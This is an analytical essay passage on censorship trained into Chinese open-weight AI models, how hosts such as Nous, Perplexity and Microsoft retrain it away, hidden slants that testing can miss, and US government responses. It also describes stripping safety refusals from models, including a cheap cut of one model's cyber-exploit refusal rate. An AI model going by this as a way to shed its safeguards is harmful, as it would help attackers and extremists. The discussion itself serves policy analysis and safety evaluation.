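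In a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users, 87 percent said they would be willing to use Chinese models, which is consistent with the title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). Running one public test, in English and Chinese, on the hundred most downloaded derivatives would give a better estimate of how many hosts remove the restrictions. It would also detect models that lost their restrictions by accident, as two of the Japanese ones may have.

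## What the case shows about embedding developer authority

Most hosts seem to run Chinese models largely unmodified, so a developer's training choices can affect answers long after the developer has lost every other form of control. Trained values persist by default, without a server, contract or inspector to enforce them, as long as hosts have no particular reason to retrain the model.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. The delivery company DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements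 with Chinese developers and had not paid them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Alibaba therefore has no contract with Airbnb to enforce or cancel, yet its training contributes to each of those exchanges. Airbnb customised Qwen for customer support, so it may well have left the political training in place, as some Japanese companies did when they adapted Qwen to their language.

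The restriction probably has no effect on nearly all of the 80,000 exchanges, because guests ask Airbnb's assistant about refunds and lost keys, and a model that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China can deal with both. It is more likely to affect people who ask about politics. Liu and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who showed that censorship can work through friction, deterring many people by making information harder to get, even if determined ones can still find it. A trained restriction creates friction for users, who have to look elsewhere, and for those hosting the model, who have to retrain it.

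The developer's influence also ends when a host switches models. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

Most trained behaviour, not just censorship, probably persists by default. Some hosts dislike political censorship enough to pay for its removal, but they have less reason to retrain a model to remove a trait that bothers nobody, such as a formal tone or a preference for one programming language.

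### Hosts who want a different model

Trained restrictions are much less effective against a host who wants to remove them. Nous cut the share of Qwen's English answers that followed the official line from 22 to 0.9 percent, and it needed nothing from Alibaba except the published weights.

However, a willing host can still fail. Perplexity's R1 1776 kept giving the official line on Taiwan in Chinese, and rounding the weights of another Perplexity model brought its refusals back. A host needs suitable hardware, tests in several languages and a source of better answers. Nous had an American model to copy from, but if every strong model had the same restriction, a host would have to extract the answers from the restricted model itself, as Microsoft apparently did with R1, or pay people to write them.

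Developers can also use licences to recover some legal control. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A licence can't physically stop anyone from retraining a model, but a listed company would probably hesitate to break one.

Political censorship is easier to remove than many other restrictions would be, because the missing answers are in history books and most foreign models can write them. Someone who suspected a model of giving biased medical advice would first have to work out what the right advice was.

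### Slants that nobody has noticed

A host can't set out to remove a behaviour it doesn't know about, and users sometimes don't know which model they have. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Cursor's customers had no particular reason to check Composer 2 for behaviour that researchers had found in Chinese models.

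Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose a slant affects one answer in a thousand (an invented figure), and a host tests the model on 803 prompts, as many as Nous used. If the prompts resemble ordinary use, the chance that none of the answers shows the slant is

0.999⁸⁰³ ≈ 0.45.

The host's test would miss the slant almost half the time, but a service with 80,000 exchanges a day would produce about 80 slanted answers daily. Even if the test turned up one slanted answer, it might look like a random mistake.

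In May 2025 the blogger Simon Willison, commenting on a post by Interconnects, argued that without the training data nobody can conclusively rule out hidden behaviour, such as backdoors in generated code. He is right, but the same applies to most American open-weight models, because few developers publish their training data. The lack of training data is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has a hidden slant.

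Hosts sometimes accidentally remove things they haven't detected, but they can't know they have removed a slant unless they can measure it. Two of the Japanese models built on Qwen lost the refusals that Ito and Takaguchi counted, although nothing suggests that their developers were trying to remove them. Hirundo retrained a Qwen model on political questions and found that three gaps in its code security were no longer significant. A host can also start from a base model, which avoids everything the developer added in post-training, known or not.

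That still leaves a subtle slant more likely to persist than a refusal. Someone who gets a refusal knows that something is wrong and may look for an edited model, but an answer that leaves out the arrests gives them no reason to look. People who retrain or edit models in response to complaints will therefore tend to remove refusals first.

Political censorship is probably one of the easiest slants to find, because researchers know which subjects are sensitive and can compare a model's answers with published government positions. They would have no similar guide if a developer trained a model to recommend the developer's own cloud service whenever someone asked for technical advice. Progress in measuring Chinese censorship is therefore only weak evidence that researchers could find a less familiar slant.

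### Limits that people want kept

Hosts can remove a refusal to help with cyberattacks in much the same way as a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, cutting the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent cost only an estimated $4,400.

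Some users want models without such limits. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes a demonstration by a government-backed counterterrorism centre, which found that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" models.

Although the methods are similar, defaults are better at censoring a subject than at stopping a skilled attacker. If 99 hosts out of 100 keep a political restriction, it still affects nearly everyone who asks about the subject. If 99 out of 100 keep a refusal to help with attacks, an attacker can still use the hundredth copy, which its owner may have put online for anyone to download. Protection against a skilled attacker therefore depends on the least restricted copy that the attacker can get.

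Safety refusals are still useful. They stop people who ask on impulse and wouldn't look for another model, and companies that sell assistants to the public have good reasons to keep them. Microsoft strengthened them when it retrained R1. A host can remove political censorship without removing safety refusals, because larger models, at least, seem to represent the two separately. The removal of political censorship is good evidence of how easily someone can remove a refusal, but not of how much harm would follow.

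### Leaving knowledge out

A refusal is cheap to remove because the model still has the ability to answer. A developer can try to prevent the ability from developing in the first place by leaving material out of training. Moonshot AI says it did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

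| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model was still far better at hacking than K3. As a share of the improvement that Moonshot would otherwise have got, the cuts held back

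(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17,

or about a sixth. The rest of the improvement presumably came from training that Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that gets better at reading code, finding bugs and using software tools will also get better at exploiting flaws, even if nobody gives it examples of attacks.

The experiment is also a limited test of leaving knowledge out. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on K3's base model and different mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material only from post-training, and K3.1 Pro still had whatever the base model had learned about hacking from its pre-training text. A model that had never read about cyberattacks might do much worse, and it might also be less useful to people who defend computer systems, since they need much of the same knowledge.

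A host would have to add whatever the model never learned, and the difficulty depends on what is missing. The host can supply a fact about 1989 by putting a page of history in the prompt. Teaching a skill such as writing exploits may take thousands of worked examples and a lot of computing power. But a model can develop much of a hacking skill from ordinary programming, while it can't work out the name of an arrested student from related facts.

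China's rules require companies to filter their training data, but this hasn't kept censored facts out of their models. R1-0528 could produce 92 percent of the facts in Casademunt and colleagues' test. If a company removed a subject completely, abliteration would work far less well than it does on refusals, but a search engine could still supply the missing facts.

Even if one developer leaves a capability out of its model, others can still include it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose weights are also public, solved 85.7 percent of the hacking tasks by Moonshot's count, more than the released Kimi model.

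### Whose authority it is

DeepSeek and Alibaba chose what to train their models on, but the Chinese government decides what a public service in China may say. Liu and colleagues describe the relationship as translation, in which the state sets broad political boundaries and companies turn them into working rules. Companies that fear punishment tend to block too much, which legal scholars call collateral censorship.

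Someone who runs the model in Toronto therefore gets a company's estimate of what the Chinese government would want, fixed at the time of training. The government doesn't learn what people ask a model running offline. This kind of censorship is also harder for outsiders to observe than deleted posts, which they can find and count, because only the person who asked a question sees the refusal.

People disagree about how to judge this arrangement. The case for the companies is that they are obeying the law where they operate, as companies everywhere have to. DeepSeek couldn't legally offer R1 to the Chinese public if the model ignored the rules on political content. It also released the weights for free and lets anyone modify them, and nobody abroad has to use them.

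This defence works better for DeepSeek's service in China than for its downloadable weights, because no rule specifically required the company to publish them with the same restrictions. Obeying Chinese law also doesn't give the restrictions any authority over people in Canada, who have no say in that law.

Critics see the releases as a way of exporting censorship. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes the restrictions as a global challenge to free speech because they also affect people outside China. The House chairmen went further in their letter to Airbnb, writing that American companies using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

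The claim about design is hard to support, since the restrictions could have reached foreign users simply because training one model for everyone was convenient. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, argues more carefully that widespread adoption embeds the Party's ideology in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This argument doesn't depend on evidence of a plan, and it fits what happened when companies in Japan and Malaysia built on Chinese models.

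The word "export" fits less well when the host knows about the restriction and keeps it, because the host then shares the responsibility. It fits much better when users don't know which model they are using. Human Rights in China also objects that DeepSeek collects users' data, but this objection applies only to the company's own service. According to IANS, the House committees accept that hosting a model on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China.

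A third view is that every developer embeds values, so Chinese companies do openly what others also do. Nous Research says all the leading labs have shown political bias. Bladon and Bent found that six of the seven models they tested shifted towards their developer's home region in post-training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a long list of choices about how a model should behave.

This view is right that no developer can offer a model without values, but that doesn't make all embedded values equally objectionable. Training a model to be polite and training it to deny a massacre both reflect someone's values, but only the second misinforms users about what happened. Models also differ in how slanted they are. On Nous's test, the models from outside China almost never gave the Chinese government's line. Nous tested only for that line, however, and a test of American officials' favourite claims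 might rank the models differently.

The three views are more compatible than they look. Legal compliance is probably the best explanation of why the restrictions exist, while the critics are right about their effect abroad. The third view mostly shows that switching to an American model means accepting a different set of choices. DeepSeek could answer many of the objections by publishing a list of the subjects on which it trained R1 to follow official positions, though a Chinese company might find that list harder to publish than the model. With the list, hosts could decide whether to accept the restrictions.

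### What replaces the restriction

Removing a restriction doesn't make a model neutral, so Lin advises developers who retrain a model to check for changes in its values as well as its abilities. Someone also has to choose the answers that replace the old ones.

Nous has described two quite different aims for its models. In 2024 it called its Hermes 3 models, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, "neutrally-aligned", meaning it intended them to follow the user's instructions without adding moral judgements. In November 2026 it introduced Arete-27B as a model trained "to reinforce Western values".

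Neutrality in the Hermes sense shifts some authority over a model to the host, who writes the system prompt, and to the user. If a host told a perfectly neutral model to defend the Chinese government, it would do so. With Arete, Nous made more of the decisions itself and stored them in the weights, as Alibaba had done before it. The important difference is that Nous announced its aim and published the training examples, so people who dislike the values can see where they came from.

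The phrase "Western values" also covers both factual corrections and changes in political opinion. It is a fact that troops killed protesters in 1989, and a model doesn't need to be Western to say so. Whether a government should leave more to the free market is a political question on which people in every Western country disagree. Nous's seven categories include both freedom of expression and the state's role in the market, but its test measures only whether answers give documented facts and whether they adopt the Chinese state's account. The results are good evidence that Arete repeats less propaganda, at least in English, but they don't show whether it now favours Western positions on open questions. Asking Qwen and Arete the same questions about taxes, privatisation and environmental regulation, with no mention of China, would help show whether it does.

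Taiwan is harder, because the facts don't settle whether to call it a country. A model can say that Taiwan governs itself, that Beijing claims it and that most countries don't formally recognise it as a state. That answer is accurate, but it would probably fail Ko's benchmark and also displease Beijing. A host who wants a one-word answer to "Is Taiwan a country?" has to choose a side, and the model will then give the host's answer as fluently as it gave the developer's.

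Nous defends its work partly as a way to stop AI systems from all sharing the same biases. Arete is an odd example of this, because Nous made it by training Qwen to imitate an American model. On the subjects tested, that made Qwen more like models whose answers are already similar. This would be a loss if the training replaced reasonable answers from Qwen with the American model's opinions, but not if it removed only denials of documented events.

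### Responses by companies and governments

Companies have responded differently to Chinese models. Perplexity, Microsoft and Nous retrained them, Airbnb and DoorDash adopted them for practical work, and others avoid them. In 2025 Interconnects warned that people vastly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own servers. But ChinaFile found that censorship wasn't deterring adoption worldwide, and the House committees put Chinese models at 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Both could be true, because a bank's compliance department applies different standards from a student downloading a model.

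The US government has concentrated on its own systems. In an order dated 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. A public notice of the order appeared on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems.

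The order also extends to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, this could include R1 1776 and Microsoft's version of R1, although both were retrained to remove the model's political restrictions. Including them would make sense if the main concern was not censorship, and EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the government cited a risk to sensitive information. That concern is much stronger for DeepSeek's online service than for weights running on an agency's own computers.

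Congress may go further by passing the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all "foreign adversary" countries' AI models from federal systems. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed the bill. It hadn't passed when he praised the DeepSeek order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Private companies don't have to follow the federal ban, but The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) suggests it could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose.

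Moolenaar's committee and the Homeland Security Committee opened their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and wrote to DoorDash in July. In the DoorDash letter, they accepted that companies had practical reasons for using Chinese models, including lower costs, more customisation and less dependence on a few American suppliers. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) cited Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

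The committees published their findings on 20 November. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, roughly the first 20 of 50 pages, they didn't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. They compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing. As the committees point out, a renamed copy of a model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower. But DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and a national network of radios can't be replaced that quickly.

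Their recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Composer 2 from such a list. It would do less about restrictions that pass from one model to another through training data, unless it also included the models that generated the data.

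The committees' call for systematic testing of Chinese models is more useful than a record of origin, which can't show how a model behaves, or a ban, which treats a carefully retrained model the same as an untouched one. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave, so the tests would need to cover several languages and everyday tasks as well as direct political questions. Testing American models the same way would also show which behaviour is specific to Chinese models.
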